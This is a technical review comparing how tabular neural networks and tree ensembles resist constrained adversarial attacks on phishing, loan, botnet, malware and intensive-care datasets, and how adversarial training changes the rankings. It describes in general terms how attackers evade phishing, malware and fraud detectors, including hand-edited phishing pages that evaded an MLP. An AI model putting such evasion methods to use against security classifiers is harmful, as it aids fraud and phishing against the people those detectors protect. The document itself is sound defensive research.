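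The fixed budget probably also contributes. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a budget of 0.5 evenly can move each of the 24,222 malware features by about 0.003, compared with 0.063 for each of the 63 phishing features. Many of the malware features also record which libraries and functions a program imports. If the dataset codes an import as 0 or 1, adding one changes the input by a distance of 1, twice the budget. The attacker can still concentrate on a few continuous features, such as the share of each byte value in the file, but those may not be enough.

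These results do not show that the classifiers are safe from malware authors. Someone who alters a real program is not limited to an L2 distance of 0.5 and may add dozens of imports at once. Djilani and colleagues note that robustness to real-world attacks could be lower in domains like malware, where the features describe the file only indirectly. The test is uninformative on this dataset, so the results give no reason to choose one network over another.

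### Is STG's lead a matter of thresholds or search effort?

STG's lead could come from a lower effective threshold. False-positive rates calculated from the published clean results allow a rough check.

The explanation fails on LCLD, where all five architectures have similar false-positive rates. STG flags about 36% of the loans that borrowers repaid, and the other four flag between 35% and 38%. Under attack, STG still keeps 53.6% accuracy, while the others keep 7.9% or less. This is the cleanest comparison in the set, and STG's lead is largest here.

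STG's threshold may explain part of its lead on URL. STG flags about 9% of legitimate addresses, VIME 7%, and the other three between 4% and 6%. But STG trained with TableGAN's synthetic rows flags only about 6% and still has a robust accuracy of 46.9%, more than four times that of RLN or TabTransformer. At equal false-positive rates, STG might be no better than VIME, but both would probably stay well ahead of the rest. On WIDS, STG flags about 22% of surviving patients and RLN 20%, which could account for STG's lead of 2.9 points. TabNet flags slightly more than STG but is by far the easiest to fool, so flagging more rows isn't enough to make a model robust.

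STG also keeps its lead when the attack runs for longer. With 1,000 MOEVA generations, its robust accuracy on URL falls from 58.0% to 43.7%, so the default score overstates its robustness. The other architectures also lose accuracy, with VIME falling to 28.5% and the remaining three to below 10%. On LCLD, STG stays at 53.6%, and on WIDS it loses about 2 points.

STG's accuracy under attack falls as the perturbation budget ε grows. On URL, doubling ε to 1 lowers it to 16.1%, about the same as VIME's 15.9%, and at ε = 5 the attack succeeds on every phishing address. On WIDS, it falls to 50.2% at ε = 1 and 7.8% at ε = 5. STG seems to force attackers to make larger changes rather than stop them from succeeding, which helps only if a real attacker is limited to small changes.

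The LCLD results at large budgets show a weakness in the attack, CAA. STG's robust accuracy is 38.5% at ε = 1 but 48.9% at ε = 5. Any change within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so a perfect attack would do at least as well with the larger budget. CAA evidently searches the larger space less effectively, and STG's true robust accuracy at ε = 5 can be no higher than about 38.5%.

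### Do the gates hide useful gradients?

Some defences look strong only because they spoil the gradients that an attack follows, a problem known as gradient masking. The network is still vulnerable, but the gradients no longer guide the attack towards inputs that fool it. Random gates could plausibly cause this, since they add noise to the gradients. A common warning sign is that an attack without gradients outperforms one that uses them.

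STG shows this sign on URL. Its robust accuracy is 72.6% under the gradient-based CAPGD and 58.2% under MOEVA, a genetic search. Adding CAPGD to MOEVA lowers robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, so CAPGD succeeds on almost no rows where MOEVA fails. CAPGD alone succeeds on about 59% of the rows where CAA succeeds against STG, compared with 98% for RLN and TabTransformer. A test that used only gradients would have overstated STG's robust accuracy by almost 15 points.

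That is a good reason not to trust CAPGD alone on this network. It does not explain STG's lead, because STG also comes first under MOEVA, which does not use gradients. The pattern is also much weaker on the other datasets. CAPGD accounts for about 85% of CAA's successes against STG on LCLD and 91% on WIDS. Its share on LCLD is lower against TabTransformer, at 69%, even though TabTransformer has no gates.

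Simonetto and colleagues also ran BF*, the older search attack, on LCLD, which offers a further check. STG keeps similar accuracy against all three methods, with 55.5% under CAPGD, 55.4% under MOEVA and 53.0% under BF*. This is the only pairing of architecture and dataset where BF* beat CAA. BF* is normally by far the weakest of the three. Against RLN, for example, it leaves 38.9% accuracy, while CAPGD leaves 0.2% and MOEVA 0.8%. The three searches are very different, so they most likely stop at about the same accuracy against STG because few other successful changes exist within the budget.

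The design of the gates also suggests that whatever spoils the gradients on URL is more likely to be in the later layers, provided that the gates are fixed at prediction time. A fixed gate only multiplies a feature by a constant, so the gradient passes through it accurately. If the gate is closed, the gradient is correctly zero, because changing that feature has no effect. Yamada and colleagues fix the gates after training, and *GRAFT* (2026), a survival analysis method that borrows them, does the same to avoid random variation in its predictions. Simonetto and colleagues do not state whether their version does, but their results suggest that it does, because STG's clean recall is identical to three decimal places across all five seeds, and random gates would probably have made it vary. The three attack papers do not investigate what spoils the gradients.

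### What happens when attacks move between networks

Djilani and colleagues ran a test that does not rely on STG's gradients. They took the altered rows that CAA had produced against one network and tested the other networks on them. A network that only hides its gradients should be vulnerable to these transferred attacks, because CAA has already found the harmful changes using another network.

The table gives robust accuracy on LCLD. Each row is the network that CAA attacked, and each column is the network that classified the resulting adversarial examples.

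| Attack built on | TabTransformer (%) | TabNet (%) | RLN (%) | STG (%) | VIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.2 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| TabTransformer | 5.6 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 59.8 | 20.5 |
| TabNet | 52.1 | 0.3 | 12.3 | 65.1 | 47.2 |
| RLN | 14.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 63.7 | 7.9 |
| STG | 59.4 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| VIME | 14.1 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 62.1 | 2.8 |

Attacks built on the other four networks have little effect on STG, which scores between 59.8% and 65.1%, compared with 66.0% on clean data. Attacks built on decision trees and foundation models leave its score in the same range. The other four networks share many weaknesses. Rows altered to fool RLN, for example, reduce TabNet to 5.5% and VIME to 7.9%.

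The scores in the row for attacks built on STG are high because CAA fails on most loans against STG and passes those loans on unaltered, so they do not mean that the attacks transfer badly. CAA lowered STG's score by 13.4 points, and the same altered loans lowered the other networks' scores by 8.6 to 10.8 points, so most of what fools STG seems to fool the others too. CAA lowered RLN's score from 68.1 to zero, but those loans lowered STG's by only 2.3 points. It seems that fooling STG requires changing something that all five networks rely on, while the other four can also be fooled by changes that have little effect on STG.

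The phishing data show a similar but weaker asymmetry. Attacks built on other models leave STG at between 81.3% and 90.0%, compared with 93.3% on clean data and 56.9% under direct attack. VIME keeps at least 85% under attacks built on any other model except STG, but a direct attack reduces it to 47.1%. Resistance to transferred attacks therefore shows that a network's weak points differ from those of other models, but the network may still have many of them. For STG, the transfer results are convincing mainly because they are consistent with the direct-attack results on LCLD.

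On the WIDS intensive-care data, transferred attacks leave STG at between 70.1% and 77.6%, against 77.6% on clean data. A direct attack reduces TabNet to 5.5%, but attacks built on the other four networks leave it at 60.1% or more. The rows that fool TabNet also have little effect on the other four, which all stay at 68% or higher. TabNet's weakness on this dataset therefore seems largely specific to TabNet. This would be consistent with an attacker exploiting its row-dependent masks, though none of the three attack papers examines the masks.

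### Do the gates drop the features an attacker can change?

The most natural explanation for the transfer results is that STG has closed its gates on features that the other networks use and an attacker can alter. This seems plausible on LCLD. If some of the 19 features that the lender controls reflect its own assessment of the borrower, as an interest rate or credit grade would, they may carry much of the useful signal. A network trained to use few features might then keep those and drop the ones that borrowers can influence.

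However, STG is not trained to do this. Its penalty depends on the number of open gates, regardless of who controls the features behind them. On another dataset, the same penalty could just as easily keep the features most useful to an attacker.

The attack results show that STG's gates cannot have closed off every feature the attacker can change on LCLD, URL or WIDS. On LCLD, the attack still lowers STG's accuracy on bad loans by 12.8 percentage points, and on URL and WIDS a large enough budget defeats STG almost completely. The gates may still remove some of the attacker's best options and leave others.

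CTU comes closest to the extreme version. An attacker can change 432 of its 756 features, yet STG stays at 95.3% even when the attack gets ten times as many generations or ten times the distance. TabTransformer, which has no gates, resists the longer search almost as well and still scores 86.5% at ten times the distance. The two networks also have the same precision and recall on clean data, to three decimal places, which suggests that both detect botnets from the same strong signal. If the attacker cannot alter that signal, a network that learns to rely on it will be robust even without gates. TabNet scores 0.0%, so not every network learns to do this.

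None of the three attack papers reports STG's gate values or tests which gates it closes, so it is uncertain whether many are closed. Simonetto and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty, λ, to maximise AUC, and a small λ would leave most gates open. In *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, the gates settled at 0 or 1 on all the synthetic datasets, but Yamada and colleagues advise stopping training early when the signal is weak, because the network may otherwise overfit. The signal in LCLD is weak, with no model reaching an AUC above 0.723, so its gates may well have stayed partly open.

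If so, the noise during training could matter more than the final gates. STG trains with every feature randomly scaled up and down, so the network may learn not to depend on the exact value of any one column. In the linear model, this would spread the weights out and keep ‖w_A‖₂ small even with every gate open. The clean scores are compatible with a smoother, slightly less accurate model. STG has the lowest AUC of the five networks on URL and LCLD and the second lowest on WIDS, though the gaps are small. The gap is large on HELOC, a dataset on homeowners' credit that Djilani and colleagues add in an appendix. STG's MCC there is 0.261, while the other four score between 0.393 and 0.421. Djilani and colleagues do not report robustness on HELOC under standard training, so it is unknown whether STG is more robust there.

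These papers test neither the noise explanation nor the one about dropped features. Training STG with the noise but with λ set to zero would help separate the two, because training would then no longer reward closing gates. If STG still scored 53.6% on LCLD, its robustness would come from the noise, which other architectures could probably use too.

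## Evidence on plain MLPs, SAINT, FT-Transformer and tree ensembles

The tables that Simonetto and colleagues published for TabularBench do not include the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plain network of fully connected layers on which many tabular designs build, or SAINT and FT-Transformer, two well-known transformers for tabular data. The gap goes back to the first version of the attack paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), in which Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues picked one network from each of three families: VIME, TabTransformer and RLN.

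The lack of a plain MLP is the most important gap. STG withstands the attack better than the other four networks, but without an MLP baseline it is unclear whether its gates make an ordinary network more robust or the other four designs make it less robust.

Other studies fill part of the gap. Djilani and colleagues ran CAA on random forests and XGBoost. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* compared a neural network with random forests under MoEvA2, an early version of MOEVA. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) attacked MLPs and TabNets, and *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) included an MLP and FT-Transformer. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) measured the attacker's budget in money instead of distance.

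| Study | Models of interest | Limit on the change | Relations between features | Rows attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues | Random forest, XGBoost | L2 distance of 0.5 | Enforced, written by hand | Critical class |
| *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* | Neural network, random forest | L2 distance | Enforced, written by hand | Critical class |
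| Ben-Tov and colleagues | MLP, TabNet | 1/30 of each numerical feature's range | Enforced, mined from data | Both classes |
| He and colleagues | Logistic regression, MLP, TabTransformer, FT-Transformer | Mostly the largest change to any one feature | Not enforced | Both classes |
| Kireev and colleagues | Logistic regression, XGBoost, TabNet | Cost to the attacker | Modifiable features treated as independent | Rows the model first got right |

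Only the tree results from Djilani and colleagues can be compared directly with the TabularBench scores. The 2021 comparison is the same kind of evidence, but it reports attack success on its own models. The remaining studies can show how two models compare within one set-up, but their percentages mean little outside it.

### Tree ensembles under CAA

A decision tree sends a row through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the hostname has more than 20 characters, until it reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. A random forest averages many trees trained separately, and XGBoost adds up trees trained one after another. A small change to a feature has no effect on the output unless the feature's value crosses a split, and then the output jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. CAPGD relies on the gradient, so only MOEVA, the genetic search, can attack these models.

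A tree's CAA score is effectively a MOEVA score, so a fair comparison uses the networks' scores under MOEVA alone. The table combines Djilani and colleagues' tree results with the 2024 MOEVA results for the networks.

| Model, standard training | LCLD (%) | URL (%) | WIDS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 27.5 | 48.3 | 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 10.3 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| STG | 55.4 | 58.2 | 68.8 |
| VIME | 24.1 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
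| RLN | 0.8 | 23.6 | 67.7 |
| TabTransformer | 10.7 | 18.2 | 59.2 |
| TabNet | 0.8 | 17.5 | 13.9 |

STG has higher robust accuracy than both ensembles on all three datasets. The random forest comes second on LCLD, third on URL and last on WIDS. XGBoost ranks clean rows better than any of the five networks on these datasets, but it has the lowest robust accuracy on URL and beats only TabNet and the random forest on WIDS.

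Using the networks' full CAA scores instead would overstate the trees' relative robustness. XGBoost's 16.3% on URL would then put it ahead of TabNet, RLN and TabTransformer, which score between 8.9% and 11.0%. Those three networks score that low only because CAA also attacks them with CAPGD. Against the search alone, all three do slightly better than XGBoost.

The tree ensembles' robustness scores may also be too high in absolute terms. MOEVA searches for rows with a lower predicted probability, but many mutations leave a tree ensemble's probability unchanged, so the search gets less guidance than it would from a network. An attacker can also use gradients from another model. Djilani and colleagues found that rows altered to fool the two foundation models also fooled random forests and XGBoost and, to a lesser extent, the deep networks.

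The random forest's 11.0% robust accuracy on WIDS is harder to interpret. Only about 9% of the patients died, and if the forest was trained without correcting for that imbalance, most of its trees may vote for survival even for many of the patients who died. The forest would then miss those deaths before the attack began, which would also lower its robust accuracy.

### Random forests against a neural network in 2021

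*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, avoids the problem of unequal attacks by using MoEvA2 as the main attack on both kinds of model. It describes its network only as a neural network, so the network is at best a stand-in for an MLP. The last two columns show how often the attack fooled the model, first with invalid rows counted and then without them.

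| Dataset | Model | Fooled, any row (%) | Fooled, valid rows only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Neural network | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| LCLD | Random forest | 61.8 | 41.5 |
| CTU-13 | Neural network | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CTU-13 | Random forest | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Malware | Random forest | 100.0 | 39.3 |
| URL | Random forest | 32.1 | 31.9 |

The random forest was much more robust to attack than the network on the two datasets where the paper tested both. This fits the 2025 results on LCLD, where the forest was again more robust than every network except STG.

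The forest seems to resist attacks for different reasons on different datasets. On the botnet data (CTU-13), MoEvA2 rarely fooled it even with rows that violated the constraints, so the constraints explain very little of its resistance. On the malware data, the attack found a misclassified version of every program and a valid version of every program, but it found a version that was both misclassified and valid for only 39.3% of them. Most of the forest's apparent robustness there came from the constraints, so a malware author who found a way around one of them might find the model much easier to fool.

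The 39.3% also seems inconsistent with TabularBench, where no network lost more than 2 percentage points on malware. Forests may be less robust than networks on this dataset, or the 2021 attack may have been less restricted. The results can't show which explanation is right because forests and networks were never tested in the same run of the attack.

### A plain MLP against TabNet

Ben-Tov and colleagues give the most direct evidence on MLPs under constraints. They trained an MLP with five hidden layers of 128 units, and a TabNet, on each of three datasets: phishing pages, customers in a bank's marketing campaign, and adults whose income the model classifies as high or low. TabNet's clean accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 points higher on each dataset, which again was no help in choosing between the two models.

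Their attack, CaFA, works in three stages.

1. A gradient attack called TabPGD changes numerical features by at most 1/30 of their range. It rounds whole numbers and, for a categorical feature, picks the category that the accumulated gradient favours.
2. A second procedure runs TabPGD repeatedly. After each run it freezes the feature that contributed least, so that the final row differs from the original in few places.
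3. A solver adjusts the row until it satisfies a set of denial constraints, which are rules stating that certain conditions cannot hold together. It may change up to half of the features to do so.

An algorithm mines the denial constraints from the training data, keeping rules that at most 1% of the data violate. One rule from the phishing data is that an address cannot contain more digits than characters. The mined rules are imperfect. Ben-Tov and colleagues used 5,000 per dataset, and about 12% of the genuine customer records in the bank test set violated at least one.

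The table shows the share of all test rows for which each attack produced a misclassified row that satisfied the mined constraints. Higher figures mean a less robust model.

| Dataset | CaFA on MLP (%) | CaFA on TabNet (%) | MoEvA2 on MLP (%) | MoEvA2 on TabNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 58.5 | 44.1 | 43.5 | 37.3 |
| Bank | 27.3 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| Adult | 32.4 | 43.7 | 20.5 | 30.7 |

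TabNet is more robust than the MLP on the phishing data and less robust on the adult data, whichever attack is used. On the bank data, the MLP looks weaker under CaFA, while TabNet looks weaker under MoEvA2.

On the bank dataset, CaFA fools TabNet slightly more often than the MLP if broken constraints are ignored, on 48.0% of rows against 44.7%. But only 37% of the rows that fooled TabNet satisfied the constraints, compared with 61% for the MLP. TabNet's lower score on this dataset is therefore due more to how often the solver could repair rows than to TabNet's resistance to being fooled. The attack also differed a little between the models, because TabNet stores categories as learned lists of numbers and CaFA had to find the category nearest to each altered list.

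The choice of constraints can affect CaFA's success rate more than the choice between the MLP and TabNet. CaFA succeeded on about 78% of bank rows with a weak set of mined constraints and about 30% with the best set. The two models differ by at most 15 points in each column pair above. This is a good reason not to compare percentages from studies that use different constraints.

The budgets differ just as much. The adult data have six numerical features, so changing each by CaFA's limit of 1/30 of its range gives an L2 distance of about 0.08, a sixth of what TabularBench allows. Categorical changes do not count towards CaFA's limit, so the attack can also change a person's occupation. In TabularBench, one such change would exceed the budget if the attack measures distance over one-hot columns.

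These results don't show where the MLP would rank in TabularBench, but they give little reason to expect a high position. On these three datasets, the MLP is roughly level with TabNet, which is among the weakest networks in TabularBench. A plain network also did poorly when Zeng and colleagues attacked it on Lending Club loans, where CAPGD alone made its ranking of the loans worse than random. STG's advantage on LCLD is therefore probably a real gain over a plain network, though only a direct test could confirm it.

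Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether such attacks are feasible on real pages. They took 11 recent phishing sites that their MLP detected and edited them by hand to match the altered rows. For one site, this meant adding a character to the address, removing a digit from it, and inserting an email function into code that never runs. Up to about 55% of the sites then evaded the MLP. The sample is small and they did not repeat the test with TabNet, but the result is stronger evidence of a practical weakness than any score on altered rows alone.

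### What changes when the budget is money

Kireev and colleagues argue that distance is the wrong limit for tables. A fraudster does not care whether a change is small, only whether it costs more than the fraud will bring in. Their attack therefore assigns a cost to each feature change and stops when the total exceeds a budget. At each step it considers every permitted change to one feature and takes the one with the best value for

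(increase in the model's score for the attacker's desired class) / (cost of the change)

The attack uses only the model's output, so the same search works on logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet. This makes it a fairer way to compare trees with networks than CAA, whose gradient stage does not work on trees.

One of the three datasets, which contains about 600,000 financial transactions, shows how much the choice of budget can matter. The attacker can change only the payment card type, email domain and device type, all of which are categorical. Under a TabularBench budget of 0.5 measured over one-hot columns, the attacker could not change any of them, so every architecture would appear perfectly robust. Under a budget measured in money, a model that relies on device type could be very easy to fool, because a different phone may cost little compared with the proceeds of fraud.

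The study is less useful for ranking architectures under the constraints used in TabularBench. Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on each other, so the attack never has to keep related columns consistent. Their tests of different search settings also average results over the three models, so they help in choosing search settings but not a model.

### FT-Transformer and its numerical tokens

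Gorishniy and colleagues introduced FT-Transformer in 2021. Its main difference from TabTransformer is the treatment of numerical columns. TabTransformer applies attention only to categories and passes numbers around it to the final layers. FT-Transformer turns every feature into a token, a list of numbers that attention layers can process. For a numerical feature with value xⱼ, the token is

Tⱼ = bⱼ + xⱼ · wⱼ

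where wⱼ and bⱼ are lists that the network learns for that feature. If a borrower's scaled income rises from 0.4 to 0.5, its token moves by 0.1 · wⱼ. A categorical feature gets a learned list for each category. The attention layers then mix all the tokens, along with an extra one that collects information for the final prediction.

An attacker who changes income can therefore also change how FT-Transformer weighs the other features, which is impossible in TabTransformer's attention layers. This could help the attacker by providing more ways to cause a wrong prediction, or hinder the attacker by making the effect of each change harder to predict. The income token doesn't obstruct a gradient attack, because it changes in proportion to income.

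He et al. tested both transformers, an MLP and logistic regression on 11 datasets. They report that the transformers were more robust than the other two models on the datasets with mixed feature types, particularly the adult income data, where attacks on the transformers needed a larger budget to reach the same success rate.

Their own list of budgets gives this claim little support. For each model, it shows the budget at which an attack's success stops rising. On the adult data, two repeated gradient attacks, PGD and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), level off at 1 for the MLP and at 0.5 for both transformers. A one-step attack levels off at 1 for the MLP and TabTransformer but at 0.3 for FT-Transformer. On Higgs, a physics dataset, all three attacks level off at 0.07 for all four models. An attack can level off early because it has fooled nearly every row or because it has got stuck, so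 these figures do not reverse the claim, but they make it hard to treat as settled.

Eight of the 11 datasets have only numerical features. TabTransformer's original design applies attention only to categorical features, so on these datasets it would amount to an MLP. Unless He and colleagues changed that design, any difference between TabTransformer and the MLP on these datasets comes from something other than attention, such as layer sizes or random variation between training runs.

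At BIM's default settings, FT-Transformer also appeared more robust at large budgets than it was. As the budget grew, the attack's success rate fell from about 35% to nearly zero on a breast cancer dataset, and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE, another physics dataset. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the network could not have become more robust. The attack had overshot because its steps were too large. When He et al. cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the iterations from 10 to 20, the drop disappeared.

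The lack of constraints is a bigger obstacle to comparison. In an earlier paper, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), He, Ouyang and colleagues listed seven properties of an imperceptible change. Three of these are plausible values, untouched immutable features and consistent relations between features. The 2025 benchmark scores only the other four, which concern distance, the number of altered features and the statistical distribution.

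Many of the altered rows in the benchmark could not exist. The adult data have 8 categorical features encoded as 99 one-hot columns. Changing a category alters two columns, so a valid row can differ from the original in at most 16 of them. PGD altered about half of the 99. The other attacks on the neural networks left nearly all categorical columns unchanged and mainly altered the numerical ones, but they were not required to preserve relations between the numerical features.

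The benchmark shows that gradient attacks can fool FT-Transformer on ordinary tables when the altered inputs need not be valid, but it doesn't show whether the model's robustness would be closer to STG's or TabNet's once the constraints apply.

### Why SAINT is harder to test

SAINT, which Somepalli and colleagues published in 2021, alternates between attention across the features of a row, much as in FT-Transformer, and attention across rows. For attention across rows, the network concatenates each row's feature tokens, compares the result with those of the other rows in the batch, and mixes in information from the most relevant rows. If a phishing address has an unusual or missing value, the network can draw on similar addresses in the same batch. SAINT can also be pretrained with a contrastive objective.

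For the other networks tested here, the prediction for a row depends only on that row once training is over. SAINT's prediction for row i has the form

h(xᵢ; x₁, …, x_b)

where x₁ to x_b are the rows in the batch. The same altered address might evade detection in one batch and fail in another, so "the attack succeeded" is incomplete without a statement of which other rows were present.

SAINT's attention between rows affects both halves of CAA. To save time, gradient attacks usually alter many rows at once and add up their losses. In an ordinary network, each row's gradient still depends only on that row's loss. In SAINT, it also includes the row's effect on the losses of all the other rows, so the attack partly changes one address to help another evade detection. The altered rows might succeed together but fail when a real detector scores one of them among unaltered addresses. MOEVA produces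 100 variants of a row in each generation, and if the model scores them as one batch, each variant attends to near-copies of itself.

Attacking only the critical class is also a problem because a batch of only phishing addresses is unlike the mixed traffic a detector would normally see. That difference could shift SAINT's predictions before the attack changes anything.

A sound test would place one altered row among a fixed set of genuine rows, then check whether the network still misclassifies it among different ones. Djilani and colleagues studied foundation models, whose predictions also depend on other rows, and assumed that the attacker could see those rows but not alter them. For SAINT, that assumption may understate what an attacker can do. Someone who submits 50 phishing addresses at once could use 49 of them to influence how the last is classified, and a distance budget for a single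 row would not account for this.

The studies compared here do not test SAINT, so they give no basis for ranking it. Tests with random noise would not be a substitute, because a network can tolerate almost any random change to a row and still fail on one found by deliberate search. He and colleagues included Gaussian noise as a baseline and classed it as ineffective, while gradient attacks on the same models often succeeded.

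## How adversarial training changes the order

Without any defence, STG is the most robust of the five networks. After adversarial training, in which a network learns from rows that an attack has altered, STG ranks first on none of the datasets and last on the intensive-care data. RLN, which detects no bad loans under attack after standard training, detects 63.0% of them after adversarial training.

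### What the networks train on

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2017, makes the average worst-case loss small instead:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training row, y its label, L the loss, and S the set of changes that the attack may make. E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that CAPGD extends. PGD changes the features of a phishing address to raise the loss but keeps the phishing label, and training then adjusts the weights towards classifying the altered row correctly. On the next pass PGD attacks the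 updated network, so the training rows keep changing. PGD also alters legitimate addresses during training, although the benchmark later attacks only phishing ones.

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues generated adversarial training examples with PGD, which ignores feature constraints, so a training row may have a hostname longer than the URL that contains it. They then tested the trained network with CAA, which produces only valid rows.

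It is less clear how far PGD moved the training rows. In the 2023 version of the attack paper, Simonetto and colleagues give a training budget of ε = 4/255, a figure from image work, where it means four brightness levels out of 255. Their scores for adversarially trained networks on URL and CTU match the 2024 scores to within 0.1 percentage points, so the networks are probably the same. Djilani and colleagues state a budget of 0.3 for defence and 0.5 for attack and cite TabularBench as the precedent, but they took the five already trained networks from that benchmark.

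The networks trained on smaller changes than they face in the test, whether the training limit of 4/255 applies to each feature or to the L2 distance. If it applies to each feature, as is usual for images, a row with 63 features can move an L2 distance of at most 0.12. If it applies to the L2 distance, the training rows moved about one thirtieth as far as CAA may move them.

### Scores before and after

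The table shows how the 2024 results without synthetic data change from standard to adversarial training. The false-positive rates, calculated from accuracy and recall in the TabularBench appendix, show whether a network's effective threshold moved.

| Dataset | Network | Clean recall (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Retention | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 → 93.9 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 0.10 → 0.60 | 6 → 8 |
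| URL | TabNet | 93.4 → 99.5 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.12 → 0.92 | 5 → 59 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 → 95.2 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.11 → 0.59 | 6 → 9 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 → 94.3 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 0.62 → 0.95 | 9 → 22 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 → 93.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 0.54 → 0.75 | 7 → 8 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 0.11 → 0.95 | 38 → 45 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.01 → undefined | 35 → 0 |
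| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 0.00 → 0.91 | 37 → 39 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 0.81 → 0.78 | 36 → 6 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 0.04 → 0.16 | 36 → 35 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 1.00 → 1.00 | below 1 |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.00 → 1.00 | below 1 |
| CTU | RLN | 97.8 → 97.3 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 0.96 → 1.00 | below 1 |
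| CTU | STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 1.00 → 1.00 | below 1 |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1 → 95.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 0.43 → 0.99 | below 1 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 → 77.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 0.61 → 0.84 | 18 → 20 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 79.7 → 98.4 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 0.07 → 0.59 | 22 → 98 |
| WIDS | RLN | 77.5 → 78.0 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 0.79 → 0.85 | 20 → 21 |
| WIDS | STG | 77.6 → 62.6 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 0.82 → 0.72 | 22 → 10 |
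| WIDS | VIME | 72.3 → 72.1 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 17 → 17 |

Adversarial training barely changes the false-positive rates of TabTransformer, RLN and VIME, so most of their gains in robust accuracy are probably real. The largest change is TabTransformer's on LCLD, from 38% to 45%, which is too small to explain much of its 62-point gain. VIME's gain on CTU is the clearest case, because its precision and recall on unaltered data stay the same to three decimal places while its robust accuracy rises from 40.8% to 94.0%.

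VIME gains much less elsewhere. On LCLD, the attack still makes it miss 84% of the bad loans it otherwise catches. Simonetto and colleagues found in 2023 that adversarially trained VIME also remained vulnerable on LCLD to attacks built on other networks, whereas the same training protected RLN and TabTransformer. On WIDS, adversarial training reduces VIME's loss under attack from 22 points to 20. RLN's loss there also falls by only a few points, from 16.6 to 11.4, but RLN had less to recover.

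In the benchmark paper's results, adversarial training does not improve robust accuracy for STG on LCLD and WIDS or for VIME on malware, although Simonetto and colleagues write that it does so in all cases. VIME's robust accuracy on malware drops from 95% to 92% because its clean recall drops by the same amount.

STG's apparent large drop on LCLD is mostly a threshold shift, as shown earlier. On WIDS, its retention falls from 0.82 to 0.72, but it also flags only 10% of surviving patients instead of 22%. Its Matthews correlation rises from 0.361 to 0.424, the highest of the ten networks trained on WIDS without synthetic data, so a hospital might well prefer this version on clean data. The lower retention does not prove that the network has become easier to fool, because a stricter threshold can lower retention by itself by leaving fewer flagged patients with scores far above it.

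TabNet's scores on LCLD, CTU and WIDS are close to meaningless because the model collapses on all three. On CTU it detects only one botnet row out of about 400 on clean data (0.2% recall), so its perfect retention means only that the attack failed on that row. On WIDS it flags 98% of the patients who survived.

Choosing STG can improve robustness about as much as adversarial training does. On URL, STG with standard training keeps 58.0%, slightly more than RLN and TabTransformer keep after adversarial training, and all three have false-positive rates of 8% or 9%. On WIDS, the best adversarially trained network, RLN, is only 2.8 points ahead of STG with standard training. On LCLD, however, adversarially trained TabTransformer and RLN beat STG's 53.6% by 17 and 9 points, though TabTransformer also flags more good loans.

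### How the gains hold up under stronger attacks

When Djilani and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks again in 2025, every score on URL, LCLD and WIDS was within 4 points of the 2024 result. They also reported results against CAPGD alone, which RLN and TabTransformer resist better than the full CAA on URL. RLN keeps 81.3% against CAPGD but only 52.3% against CAA, and TabTransformer keeps 81.0% and 52.9%. CAPGD alone accounted for 98% of CAA's successes against these two networks before adversarial training, and accounts for about a third afterwards.

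Training on gradient attacks therefore blocks much of what a gradient attack can find, but MOEVA's genetic search still finds other valid rows that fool the models. Testing these two phishing detectors with CAPGD alone would overstate their robust accuracy by nearly 30 points. The gap is much smaller on LCLD and WIDS, where adding MOEVA lowers the robust accuracy of RLN and TabTransformer by at most 1.3 further points.

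A longer search widens the gap on URL. In the 2023 tests, Simonetto and colleagues raised MOEVA's budget from 100 generations of 100 offspring to 200 generations of 200, which quadruples the number of queries. The accuracy of adversarially trained RLN fell from 56.3% to 40.3%, and TabTransformer's from 56.8% to 41.5%. They describe this as halving, which overstates the drop. On LCLD, the same increase barely affected either network.

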